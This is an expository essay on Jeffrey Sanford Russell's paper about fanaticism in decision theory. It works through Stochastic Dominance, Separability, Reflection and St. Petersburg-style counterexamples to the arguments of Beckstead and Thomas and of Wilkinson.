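# Jeffrey Sanford Russell's "On Two Arguments for Fanaticism"

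## What fanaticism claims and what is needed to judge it

In ethics and decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however large, is worth less than some tiny chance of a big enough good. It follows from fairly ordinary assumptions, so although the view sounds implausible, anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one of those assumptions. In *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023), Jeffrey Sanford Russell, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, examined two of the best arguments for it. He finds neither persuasive, but says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

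Russell worries about a choice between saving 100,000 people for certain and lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently cripple its prospects) by one part in 10²⁴. Lowering the risk by so little will almost certainly achieve nothing. But Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that humanity could one day settle the stars, and that this future would hold so many happy lives that standard utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. Russell reports that, on Bostrom's "most conservative" estimate, the tiny reduction in risk is better than saving the 100,000 people.

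Bostrom's essay doesn't contain that comparison, but his estimates can be used to check it. A 10⁻²⁴ chance of saving N lives matches 100,000 sure ones, on average, when N is 10²⁹. Bostrom supposes 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, with 10¹⁰ people around each. That makes 10²³ people alive at a time, and a 10⁻²⁴ chance of saving them all is worth only a tenth of a life on average. The total therefore depends on how long the settlement lasts. Bostrom converts the same count into a rate of more than 10¹³ lives per second, and at 10¹³ per second, reaching 10²⁹ takes about 300 million years. He measures the lifespan of galaxies in billions of years, so Russell's figure is plausible if the settlement lasts for a decent fraction of that time. If the people are simulated minds running on computers, Bostrom's estimate is 10²⁹ lives per second, so one second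 would be enough. Bostrom's own comparison is much more modest. He says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years in settling space.

It can be reasonable to sacrifice something important for a small chance of preventing a much greater harm. In Russell's everyday example, Kayla has a minor cough and skips her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there and the cough might be COVID-19. It's probably allergies, so she is probably giving up something important for nothing, but staying away can still be the right call. The dispute is over whether some probabilities are so small that no stake could justify such a sacrifice. This matters in practice because money that could prevent thousands of cases of malaria could instead be used to very slightly lower the risk of extreme catastrophes from pandemics, climate change or artificial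 intelligence.

### The exact claim

Russell defines a positive and a negative thesis:

- *Fanaticism*: for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, some finite good y is such that y with probability p is better than x for sure.
- *Negative Fanaticism*: for any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, some finite loss y is such that y with probability p is worse than x for sure.

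The prize is chosen after the sure good and the probability are fixed, so it can be as large as the gamble needs. To reject Fanaticism, you therefore need only one sure good and one probability for which no finite prize makes the gamble better. The prize must be finite, unlike in Pascal's wager. Russell expects the positive and negative theses to be either both true or both false, since suffering can grow as large as happiness can, but he notes that this isn't logically necessary. He mostly works with the positive thesis.

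Fanaticism combines a claim about value, that some finite things are enormously good, with a claim about risk, that a minute chance of something enormously good can be worth a large sacrifice. You could therefore resist it by holding that value is bounded, for example by discounting future lives exponentially, or you could agree that some things are that good but deny that a tiny chance of one counts in proportion. Separating the two claims requires a scale of value that doesn't depend on how we trade off risks, and not every theory supplies one. But the definition of Fanaticism only uses the word "better", so we can judge it without settling whether there is such a scale.

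The simplest argument for Fanaticism combines total utilitarianism, on which an outcome's value is the total happiness in it, with expected value theory, on which you value a gamble by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose all lives are equally happy, so that n lives have value n. Then x lives for sure are worth x, a chance p of y lives is worth p × y, and the gamble is better whenever y is greater than x/p. Such a y exists for every x and every p above zero, which is what Fanaticism requires. In Russell's example, x is 100,000 and p is 10⁻²⁴, so the gamble is better whenever y is above 10²⁹. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that, given expected value theory, Fanaticism about some type of good is true exactly when the value of finite amounts of it has no upper limit.

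Dropping only one of these two assumptions often isn't enough to avoid Fanaticism. Suppose extra lives count for less and less, so that n lives have value √n. The gamble is then better when p√y is greater than √x, which means y is greater than x/p². The same condition applies if lives count in full but you dislike long shots and square the probability of winning before you multiply. In Russell's example, the required population rises from 10²⁹ to 10⁵³, which is enormous but still finite. Avoiding Fanaticism takes a more drastic change, such as putting a ceiling on value or ignoring small enough probabilities.

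### Comparing gambles

To test arguments for Fanaticism without assuming expected value theory from the start, Russell needs some more basic way to compare gambles. A *state* is one way for the uncertain facts to turn out, an *outcome* is what you end up with, and a *prospect* assigns an outcome to every state. Here are three prospects that depend on one toss of a fair coin, with outcomes in numbers of happy lives:

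| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A′ | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average utility. If utility is just the number of lives, A and A′ each score 2 and B scores 1. Utility is *bounded* if it has a ceiling and a floor that no outcome can pass. For instance, let n lives have utility n/(n + 1). One life then has utility 1/2, nine lives have 9/10, and no number of lives reaches 1. A 40% chance of any number of lives, and otherwise none, has an expected utility below 0.4, so it's worse than a single life for sure. Fanaticism therefore fails on this scale, even at a probability as high as 40%. Someone can accept a bounded utility scale for weighing risks and still hold that value itself has no limit.

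Some comparisons don't need utilities. A′ is better than B whichever way the coin lands, so A′ *statewise dominates* B. A doesn't statewise dominate B, because on tails it gives one life and B gives two. But A and A′ are *stochastically equivalent*, which means that each outcome is as likely under A as under A′. They differ only in which side of the coin goes with which outcome. If A is as good as A′, and A′ is better than B, then A is better than B. *Stochastic Dominance* is the general principle that a prospect X is better than a prospect Y if X is stochastically equivalent to a prospect that statewise dominates Y.

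An earlier draft of *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) stated the principle in terms of probabilities. It compares how likely each prospect is to turn out at least as well as any given outcome. The probability of at least one life is 1 for A and 1/2 for B. For at least two lives it's 1/2 for both, and for at least three it's 1/2 for A and 0 for B. A's probability is never lower and sometimes higher, so A is better. This version is slightly more demanding because it also covers cases where one prospect ties with the other in some states and is better in the rest. Russell's arguments only need cases where one prospect is better in every state.

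Most of the trouble comes from gambles with infinitely many possible prizes. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli posed as a problem in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, then 1/8 × 8), so the total grows without limit. If the prizes are happy lives and we value gambles by the expected number of lives, the game is better than any sure number of lives. It's better than 1,000 lives for sure, for example, although the chance of getting more than 1,000 is only 1 in 512. It's also better than each of its own prizes, so whatever you win, you would rather have kept the unplayed gamble. This can't happen if utility is bounded, because no gamble's expected utility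 can exceed the bound.

### Is Stochastic Dominance safe?

Russell defends the principle by defending its two halves. He isn't sure what we'd be doing when we compare prospects if we gave up statewise dominance, and writes that "if dominance reasoning is wrong, then I don't want to be right". We care about how things turn out, and ranking prospects is supposed to guide us towards better outcomes. When one option is sure to turn out better, we already know everything we wanted to learn from the ranking.

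The other half, that stochastically equivalent prospects are equally good, is more open to doubt, and Russell offers a possible counterexample. The probability that an ideally sharp dart hits one particular point may be zero. One prospect spares a child from malaria if the dart hits that point and otherwise does nothing, while another does nothing whatever happens. Both have probability one of doing nothing, so they're stochastically equivalent, yet the first may be better because it gives the child a chance. Russell therefore allows that equal goodness may require more than equal probabilities. But his own arguments use coins, as in two copies of a St. Petersburg-style game where one starts counting at the first toss and the other at an extra toss made beforehand. To rank these differently, you'd have to think it matters morally which fair coins we toss, and Russell finds that untenable.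 I think most readers will agree, and it helps that many theorists who reject other parts of expected utility theory still accept Stochastic Dominance.

Stochastic Dominance also has wide support among theorists who reject other parts of expected utility theory.

It is open to dispute, though. In *Preference for equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) studied the same kind of unbounded gamble and concluded instead that gambles with the same probabilities can differ in value, so that preference depends on more than utility and probability. They proved that, for such gambles, you can't both respect sure-win dominance and be indifferent between all gambles with the same probabilities. The proof also assumes that if you're indifferent between two gambles, you're indifferent between their difference and the status quo. The conflict disappears if utilities are bounded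 or there are only finitely many possible prizes.

Russell doesn't refute this. He grants that the paradoxes force us to give up some plausible principle, but he judges this one a poor one to give up. The coin example makes that judgement reasonable. But nearly all of his results rely on Stochastic Dominance or its equivalence half, so someone who sides with Seidenfeld and colleagues can accept his theorems and still resist his conclusions.

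### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas show why Fanaticism is hard to reject. Suppose you're on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks well worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

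There are three ways to respond. You can be *reckless*, which amounts to accepting Fanaticism, and agree that the last ticket is better than the first. You can be *timid* and refuse one of the swaps, holding that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Or you can deny that betterness is *transitive* and say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of these features, whatever the exact numbers in the story. The same trilemma arises for years of suffering, where they find timidity even harder to believe, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to get any less bad.

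Russell assumes transitivity throughout, mainly to keep the problem manageable. He doesn't assume that we can compare every pair of prospects, so two prospects may not be equally good even though neither is better. Given transitivity, we have to choose between Fanaticism and timidity. Both are hard to believe, and we can't use the devil's story to decide between them, so defenders of Fanaticism look for further problems with timidity.

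### The two arguments Russell tests

Beckstead and Thomas's *argument from strange dependence on distant space and time* aims to show that, if you're timid, which option is best can depend on what happens in remote places you can't affect. It relies on Separability, roughly the idea that a distant background common to both options shouldn't change which is better. The last step, from rejecting timidity to Fanaticism, is the continuum argument, the chain of small trades that the devil exploits. Russell accepts that step as "just math" and challenges Separability.

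*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) offers several arguments for Fanaticism, including a continuum argument and one about events in ancient Egypt. Russell tests the *Indology argument*, which Wilkinson considers his most compelling. It concerns uncertainty about the ancient Indus Valley. According to the argument, if you reject Fanaticism, you must sometimes rank two options differently from how you already know you'd rank them if you learned more. The argument relies on Reflection, which ties your present ranking to the rankings you'd have after learning the answer to a question. Russell proves that the general forms of Separability and Reflection count against Fanaticism, while restricted versions of them, with some extra assumptions, support it.

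The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, released "On Two Arguments for Fanaticism" as a working paper in October 2021, and the journal *Noûs* published it in June 2023. In the working paper, Russell stated that Separability and Stochastic Dominance, plus a few other assumptions, rule out Fanaticism, but he left out the proof because it was more complicated than the others. The published version includes it as Theorem 8. The Philosopher's Annual, whose editors try to pick the ten best philosophy articles of each year, selected the paper for its volume on the literature of 2023.

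## Checking the argument from distant galaxies

The argument from strange dependence on distant space and time starts from a comparison that is hard to dispute. Suppose you can create either a million happy lives with probability 99.9% or 1,000 happy lives with probability 0.1%. The first option is better, since it offers far more lives and is far more likely to succeed. Russell's general principle, *More is Better*, is that a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better than a much lower chance of fewer. He assumes for the moment that only the number of happy lives matters, so any two outcomes with the same number are equally good.

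Now suppose that a distant galaxy you can't affect may contain another 1,000 happy lives, in exactly the states where the million would exist. Call your two options Big and Small, and the distant galaxy's contribution B.

| Prospect | 99.9% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Small | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 0 |
| Big + B | 1,001,000 | 0 |
| Small + B | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding B turns the easy comparison into one of the devil's trades. Small + B is 1,000 lives for sure, and Big + B is a 99.9% chance of 1,001,000 lives. Big was better than Small, so if the distant lives make no difference to which option is better, Big + B must be better than Small + B. This step relies on *Separability*, the principle that X is better than Y exactly when X plus any background prospect is better than Y plus the same background prospect. Together with More is Better, Separability implies what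 Russell calls *Anti-Timidity*, the claim that a chance of vastly more lives is better than a slightly higher chance of fewer.

The continuum argument then repeats the trade until only a tiny chance of an enormous number of lives is left. By transitivity, that chance is better than the 1,000 lives you could have had for sure. The same reasoning works for any number of lives and any probability above zero, so More is Better and Separability lead to Fanaticism as long as only the number of lives counts. This is Russell's Theorem 1, which he credits to Beckstead and Thomas.

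Anyone who accepts transitivity but rejects Fanaticism must refuse one of these trades, and so must let the distant galaxy matter. Beckstead and Thomas make this look as bad as possible with a case where one option creates a trillion times as many lives as the other, with a trillion times the probability, and a timid theory still doesn't rank it as better.

### A proof without the chain

Russell has a shorter proof that uses Stochastic Dominance instead of a long series of trades. With illustrative numbers, the choice is between 10 lives for sure and a 1% chance of 1,010. The background has no lives if the gamble wins. If it loses, the background has 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000 lives, each with an overall chance of 0.99%.

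| Prospect | 1% | 0.99% | 0.99% | … | 0.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 10 | 10 | 10 | … | 10 |
| Gamble | 1,010 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 20 | … | 1,000 |
| Sure thing + B | 10 | 20 | 30 | … | 1,010 |
| Gamble + B | 1,010 | 10 | 20 | … | 1,000 |

Both combined prospects can result in any multiple of ten from 10 to 1,010. Sure thing + B has a 1% chance of 10 and a 0.99% chance of each of the rest. Gamble + B has a 1% chance of 1,010 and a 0.99% chance of each of the rest. Gamble + B differs only in moving 0.01 percentage points of probability from the worst total to the best, so it stochastically dominates Sure thing + B and is therefore better. By Separability, we can remove B from both sides, so the 1% chance of 1,010 lives is better than 10 lives for sure.

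Here the two prospects tie across most of the probability, so the argument uses the version of Stochastic Dominance that allows ties. It doesn't need that version if the background rises in steps of 11 lives and the prize is 1,111, because Gamble + B is then equivalent to a prospect that beats Sure thing + B in every state.

The prize doesn't have to be especially large. A 1% chance of 1,010 lives has an expected value of 10.1 lives, barely more than the sure 10. The construction works whenever the prize is a whole multiple of the sure good and the gamble has the higher expected value. So these premises lead to something close to expected value theory for such gambles, which is a much stronger claim than Fanaticism.

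### Separability against Stochastic Dominance

Russell nevertheless thinks the argument from Theorem 1 is unsound, because Separability contradicts Stochastic Dominance. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved the underlying result, and Goodsell (2020) applied it to population ethics in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*.

Let W be a St. Petersburg lottery for happy lives, which creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives depending on when a main coin first lands heads. X and Y also depend on a separate bonus coin. X creates one life if the bonus coin lands heads, and one fewer than twice as many lives as W if it lands tails. Y is the same with the bonus coin's heads and tails swapped. In the table, H2 means that the bonus coin landed heads and the main coin first landed heads on its second toss.

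| State | H1 | H2 | H3 | … | T1 | T2 | T3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | … | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 3 | 7 | 15 | … |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

W has a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4 and a 1/8 chance of 8. X has a 1/2 chance of 1 life, because it creates 1 life in every H state, then a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7. X has the same probabilities as a lottery that always creates one life fewer than W, so W stochastically dominates X. Y has the same probabilities as X, so W stochastically dominates Y too.

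W + W has one copy of W here and another in the distant galaxy. W is better than X, so by Separability W + W is better than X + W. W is also better than Y, so X + W is better than X + Y. So W + W is better than X + Y. But the two create the same total number of lives in every state. In H1, X + Y creates 1 + 3 lives and W + W creates 2 + 2. In H2 it's 1 + 7 against 4 + 4, in T3 it's 15 + 1 against 8 + 8, and so on. A prospect can't be better than one that is sure to turn out just as well. So Stochastic Dominance and Separability can't both be true if only the number of lives counts, which is Russell's Theorem 2.

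W's dominance over X depends on the infinite list of prizes. In the H states, W beats X by 1, 3, 7 and so on, and in the T states it loses by the same amounts. W dominates X only if we ignore which states the prizes fall in and compare their probabilities. Suppose we stop the game at the third toss and create 8 lives even if that toss lands tails. X then has a 1/8 chance of 15 lives, which W can't match, so W no longer dominates X, and the two have the same expected number of lives. The full game has no last prize, so X never gets this compensating chance of the largest outcome.

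A case from Goodsell makes the failure easier to picture. God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, then presses a red or a blue button at random. You must set up one of the buttons so that pressing it creates 2ⁿ happy people on Jupiter, where n is the number of tosses. A representative of Saturn will set up the blue button to create 2ⁿ happy people there. If you choose red, exactly one planet gets its people, so there's a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. If you choose blue, there's a 1/2 chance of nobody, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Red is better by Stochastic Dominance. If Saturn's representative had picked red, blue would have been better for you. So to know which button is better, you need to know which one Saturn's representative picked, even though you can't affect what happens on Saturn and neither choice gives any possible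 person a better chance of existing.

So if Stochastic Dominance is true, either Separability is false or the number of lives isn't all that matters. Theorem 1 needs Separability and the assumption that only the number of lives matters, so it can't show that Fanaticism is true, although Fanaticism may be true for some other reason.

### Blaming the simplification instead

The simplification that only the number of lives matters may be at fault. It implies that we can move lives between galaxies without any loss of value, which may be wrong if, say, relationships between people in the same galaxy matter morally. Russell therefore replaces it with a weaker assumption, *Compensation*. For any good outcome nearby and any good outcome far away, some nearby good is exactly as good as the two together, and so is some distant good. Any loss of value nearby can then be offset by enough value far away,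 and vice versa.

This doesn't rescue the argument, because both the proof of Fanaticism and the inconsistency generalise. Theorem 3 is that Stochastic Dominance, Compensation and a restricted form of Separability imply Fanaticism. Theorem 4 is that Stochastic Dominance, Compensation and full Separability are inconsistent. To prove Theorem 4, Russell rebuilds the table above without counting lives, using Compensation to find prizes for X and Y that are good enough to replace two W-like prizes at once. Rejecting Compensation would avoid the contradiction and may save Separability, but the shorter proof of Fanaticism also used Compensation, to build the background's rising steps and the prize, so the argument for Fanaticism no longer works. You'd also have to accept something odd about value, such as a galaxy so full of good lives that no further improvement there could make up for a large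 loss here.

In Theorem 8, Russell shows that Stochastic Dominance and Separability rule out Fanaticism even without Compensation, given two modest assumptions. *Symmetry* is the assumption that for anything that could happen nearby, something at least as good could happen far away, and vice versa. *Directed Set* is the assumption that for any two nearby outcomes, some nearby outcome is at least as good as both, and likewise for distant ones.

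The proof starts with any nearby good and any distant good. If Fanaticism is true, there's some package, with a nearby part u and a distant part v, such that a 50% chance of the package is better than having the original pair for sure. Say you get the package if a coin lands heads. Moving v from heads to tails doesn't change its probability, so by Stochastic Dominance and Separability, getting u on heads and v on tails is just as good. By Symmetry, some nearby good is at least as good as v, and by Directed Set, some nearby good z is at least as good as both that and u. Getting z for sure is therefore at least as good as the original pair. The same reasoning shows that the pair has a distant replacement too, and the proof of Theorem 4 needed only these two replacements from Compensation.

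The proof only uses a probability of one half. On these assumptions, some finite good is so valuable that no 50% chance of a finite prize, however large, is better. That's a lot to accept in order to keep Separability, and most people who dislike Fanaticism only object to gambling on tiny probabilities.

### Is a restricted principle enough?

Beckstead and Thomas anticipate part of this, writing that perhaps "modest violations of separability would be acceptable" and that their target is the dramatic violations that come with timidity. They have a point, since Theorem 2 requires infinitely many possible prizes, while a timid theory violates Separability in tables as small as the one with Big and Small. Russell isn't sure how they'd distinguish modest violations from dramatic ones. He grants that Separability could fail elsewhere and still hold in their cases, but thinks its failure should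 make us much less confident about those cases. If a lottery in another galaxy can change which of W and X you should choose, what is best does depend on distant events in strange ways. This seems right to me only as a point about intuition. It weakens the evidence against timidity, but it doesn't make the trillion-to-one case any easier to accept.

A more precise repair is *Simple Separability*, which restricts Separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. It is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and is the restricted form in Theorem 3. The background in the worked example had only 101 possible outcomes, so the proof still works. Russell questions why anyone would believe Simple Separability. The natural reason is that whatever is the same under both options is irrelevant to which is better, but that reason supports full Separability, which is false. He leaves open whether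 simple prospects are special in some way. Goodsell raises the same worry about a finite version of a related principle, though he adds that a plausible idea can remain tenable even when its most general form fails.

The natural reason doesn't have to lead to Fanaticism, either. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) favours difference-making discounting, on which you subtract whatever would happen anyway and then ignore tiny chances of making an enormous difference. Suppose a charity would save 1,000 lives for sure, while speculative research has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. On Barrett's view, the charity is better even if there's already a 1% chance of 10²⁷ lives whatever you do, because the research would still almost certainly make no difference. But this view conflicts with Stochastic Dominance. If you ignore chances of 1% or less, you'll take the 10 sure lives in the worked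 example whatever the background, even though Gamble + B stochastically dominates Sure thing + B. With a lower threshold, you can build the same kind of example from a less likely gamble.

### Wilkinson's independent backgrounds

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, accepts that the original argument fails and tries to replace it. He rejects Simple Separability partly for Russell's reason. He also objects that it would let our choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St. Petersburg game, and that it would often fail to apply in practice. Even if you were certain that the value of everything in ancient Egypt was between 0 and 1,000, it could still take infinitely many values.

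Under his own restriction, *Separability for Independent Options*, X is at least as good as Y exactly when X + Z is at least as good as Y + Z, provided that Z's value is probabilistically independent of both X and Y. Independence here means that learning how your option turned out would tell you nothing about how Z turned out. The restriction blocks Russell's counterexample, in which W, X and Y all depend on the same coins. It also blocks both proofs of Fanaticism above, because their backgrounds depend on whether the gamble wins. Wilkinson therefore needs a different background, which he gets from a theorem by the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

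Suppose the choice is between 10 lives for sure and a 1% chance of 10,000. Suppose also that the background is independent of the gamble and very uncertain, with some chance of being extremely good or extremely bad (a miserable life counts as minus one happy life). For any target total, the 10 sure lives make the difference only if the background falls short of the target by 10 or less, while a winning gamble makes the difference if the background falls short by up to 10,000. If the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and an exponential tail on each side, with a scale of 2,000 lives, it is at least 199 times as likely to fall in the wider range as in the narrower one, whatever the target. Since 1% of 199 is more than 1, the gamble plus the background is more likely to reach every target than the sure lives plus the background. The gamble is therefore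 better with the background by Stochastic Dominance, and still better without it by Wilkinson's principle.

Wilkinson first argues that we should accept this principle even if full Separability is false, because we should keep as much of the Egyptology intuition as Stochastic Dominance and transitivity allow. This explains why we have to give up full Separability, but not how much of it we should keep, since Simple Separability is also consistent with Stochastic Dominance.

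Wilkinson rejects a seemingly better defence of his restriction, which appeals to attitudes to risk. A correlated background can turn an option into a hedge, but an independent one can't. In the first table, Small yields lives only where B doesn't, so Small + B guarantees 1,000 lives, and a cautious person could value that guarantee. He objects that his principle and Stochastic Dominance together imply almost all the verdicts of expected value theory, which leaves hardly any room for caution. He also considers the principle that an option is better if it would be better given every possible answer to some question. This would support his restriction, but it conflicts with Fanaticism and Stochastic Dominance when the question has infinitely many possible answers.

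He settles on a weaker version, the *Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle*. Suppose that X is at least as good as Y given every possible answer to a question, and that each answer leaves you with the same pair of options, except that all the outcomes shift up or down by a constant. Then X is at least as good as Y overall. If the question is how an independent background turned out, each answer only adds a fixed amount to both options. A correlated background changes the choice itself, so the principle doesn't extend to full Separability.

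This partly answers Russell's doubt. It identifies a real difference between the cases Wilkinson keeps and the ones he drops, which nobody has done for Simple Separability. But to derive his restriction from this difference, Wilkinson also has to assume that adding a constant to every outcome never changes which option is better. Opponents of Fanaticism can deny this. On the bounded scale where n lives have utility n/(n + 1), 10 lives for sure are better than a 50% chance of 30, but adding 1,000 lives to every outcome makes the gamble better. Wilkinson replies that differences in value matter more fundamentally than absolute amounts, but he admits that you may disagree.

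Goodsell's *Symmetries of Value* (2025) examines a closely related principle about shifting and stretching utilities. He argues that the principle is a substantial extra axiom, which doesn't follow from the fact that utility has no natural zero or unit. He also shows that the principle is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and unbounded utility. This consistency is reassuring if you already accept Fanaticism, but it gives someone with a bounded utility scale no reason to change their mind.

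Wilkinson's argument also needs backgrounds that can be arbitrarily bad. If the background had a worst case, the gamble could lose exactly when the worst case occurred, and the total would be lower than anything possible with the sure thing. A utility function that Russell uses elsewhere shows that no such background would help. Suppose there are only happy lives, and n of them have utility −2⁻ⁿ. Then zero lives have utility −1, one life has utility −1/2, and no number of lives reaches 0. Adding an independent background multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same positive number, so it never changes their ranking. Ranking options by this expected utility satisfies both Stochastic Dominance and Wilkinson's principle, yet one life for sure is better than a 1% chance of any number of lives.

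## Checking the Indology argument

The Indology argument also involves a background you can't affect, but it depends on what you'd conclude if you learned how that background had turned out. Wilkinson starts with a background you already know about. Suppose you're choosing between two policies and learn that a million more people thrived in ancient Egypt than you had thought. Neither policy affects them, so the news shouldn't change which policy is better. The general principle, *Background Independence*, is that X is better than Y exactly when X plus a fixed background outcome is better than Y plus the same outcome. This is Separability restricted to backgrounds without uncertainty.

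Philosophers first used the Egyptian example against the view that an outcome is as good as the average life in it. On that view, whether you should create another person can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness affects whether the new life would raise or lower the average. Anyone who rejects Background Independence faces the same objection about risky choices, so Wilkinson accepts the principle. Russell grants that Background Independence avoids the problem with full Separability, because a fixed background is the same in every state and so can't offset one option's bad results but not the other's.

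### Why uncertainty favours the gamble

If you accept Background Independence and reject Fanaticism, your uncertainty about ancient Egypt can still change your choice, even though no fact about ancient Egypt can. For example, suppose you think a 10% chance of 26 lives isn't better than one life for sure. Most opponents of Fanaticism object to such gambles only when the probability is much smaller, but 10% keeps the numbers manageable.

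I now add an independent background worth n lives, where n can be any whole number, positive or negative, and has probability proportional to 2^(−0.04|n|). A negative n means that misery outweighed happiness. Zero is the most likely value, at about 1.4%, and each step away from zero is about 2.7% less likely than the one before.

If your target is, for example, a total of at least one life, the sure life gets you there when the background is 0 or more, which has a probability of 50.7%. The gamble gets you there if the background is 1 or more, or if you win and the background is at least −25. The probability of that is 51.9%, so the gamble gives you a better chance of reaching the target.

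The same holds for every other target because, as with the Laplace background, a win can make up a much wider range of shortfalls than the sure life can. A win makes up the shortfall at 26 background values, which together are always at least 18.7 times as likely as the single value at which the sure life does. A tenth of 18.7 is more than 1, so the gamble plus the background stochastically dominates the sure life plus the background.

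This example follows the recipe in Russell's Lemma 3, which he adapted from Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019). It works only if the background probabilities fall slowly enough on the bad side. When the target is a very bad total, every background value below the one the sure life needs to reach it is less likely than that one. If each step down lowered the probability by 10% or more, the needed value and any finite number of values below it would together be less than ten times as likely as the needed value alone, so no prize would be big enough. A bell curve fails however wide it is, because each step further into its tail lowers the probability by a larger percentage. A background with a worst value also fails, as before.

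Long shots need a much wider background to be stochastically dominant. Tarsney considers an option that has a 50% chance of losing one life and some smaller chance of saving two, against a background that is 95% likely to lie within 500 lives of zero. The option is better than doing nothing in expected value if the chance of saving two is above 25%, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the option might save 2,000 lives instead of two, it is better in expected value above 0.025% but dominant only above about 0.3%. For any given background, there is a probability below which no number of lives saved would make the option dominant.

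Our uncertainty about the Indus Valley is too narrow for real fanatical choices. To make a 10⁻²⁴ chance dominate 100,000 sure lives, a background of this shape would have to be spread over something like 10²⁹ lives, and nobody is that unsure about one Bronze Age civilisation. Wilkinson concedes that you may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out the troublesome backgrounds, but finds it absurd that your uncertainty about it could matter at all. He also cites Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about how many planets are inhabited is wide enough for probabilities down to about one in a billion. The principles in the argument are meant to cover every possible prospect, so a far-fetched background is still a fair test of them.

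### What the excavation would tell you

The Indus Valley Civilisation lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and covered more land than ancient Egypt or Mesopotamia, but archaeologists began excavating its key sites much later than theirs. Suppose the background uncertainty is about the value of what happened there, and years of research would reveal that value exactly.

Once you knew that value, you'd be comparing the gamble plus a constant with the sure life plus the same constant. By Background Independence, you'd conclude that the gamble isn't better, whatever the constant was. But by Stochastic Dominance, the gamble is better while you're still uncertain. So you must rank it higher now, even though you're certain that you'd withdraw that ranking whatever you found. Wilkinson finds this "far more absurd than simply accepting Fanaticism". He adds that the argument doesn't depend on adding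 up lives. If you care about average welfare instead, the background can be an identical gift of unknown value to everyone in the world.

Russell takes the judgement to rest on a principle he calls *Negative Reflection*: if, on every possible answer to a question, X isn't better than Y, then X isn't better than Y before you know the answer. Wilkinson compares his claim to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle for beliefs, on which you should already give a hypothesis a certain probability if you'd give it that probability whatever the answer turned out to be. Russell requires every possible answer to have a probability above zero. Wilkinson's original background was continuous, so each exact value had probability zero. Russell avoids the technical problems this causes by using discrete values, as in the example above.

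With this principle in place, the argument is short, and it doesn't need to start by supposing that Fanaticism is false:

1. By Stochastic Dominance, the gamble plus the background is better than the sure life plus the background.
2. By Negative Reflection, there must be some value of the background given which the gamble is better. Otherwise it wouldn't be better overall.
3. By Background Independence, we can remove that value from both sides, so the gamble is better than the sure life.

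The same steps work for any sure good and any probability above zero, so Fanaticism follows. Russell's Theorem 5 generalizes the argument by replacing the counts of lives with Compensation and a negative counterpart, on which enough harm far away can cancel any gain nearby.

### Reflection rules Fanaticism out

The main objection is that two of these premises already imply that Fanaticism is false. If Fanaticism is true, you can build a list of prizes that grows so fast that a small chance of each prize is better than getting the previous prize for certain. If you value gambles by the expected number of lives, the list could run 0, 1, 9, 145, 4,641, 297,025 and so on. The third prize is 9 because a 1/8 chance of 9 lives is worth slightly more than one life. The fourth is 145 because a 1/16 chance of 145 is worth slightly more than 9. Other fanatical theories may need larger prizes, but Fanaticism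 guarantees that large enough ones exist.

Now suppose we toss two coins, A and B, until each has landed heads. X pays the prize set by coin A's result, and Y pays one prize higher than the one set by coin B's result.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
| X (coin A) | 0 | 1 | 9 | 145 | 4,641 | … |
| Y (coin B) | 1 | 9 | 145 | 4,641 | 297,025 | … |

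If Y used coin A instead, it would have a better outcome than X however the coin landed. Changing the coin doesn't change the probabilities, so Y stochastically dominates X and is therefore better.

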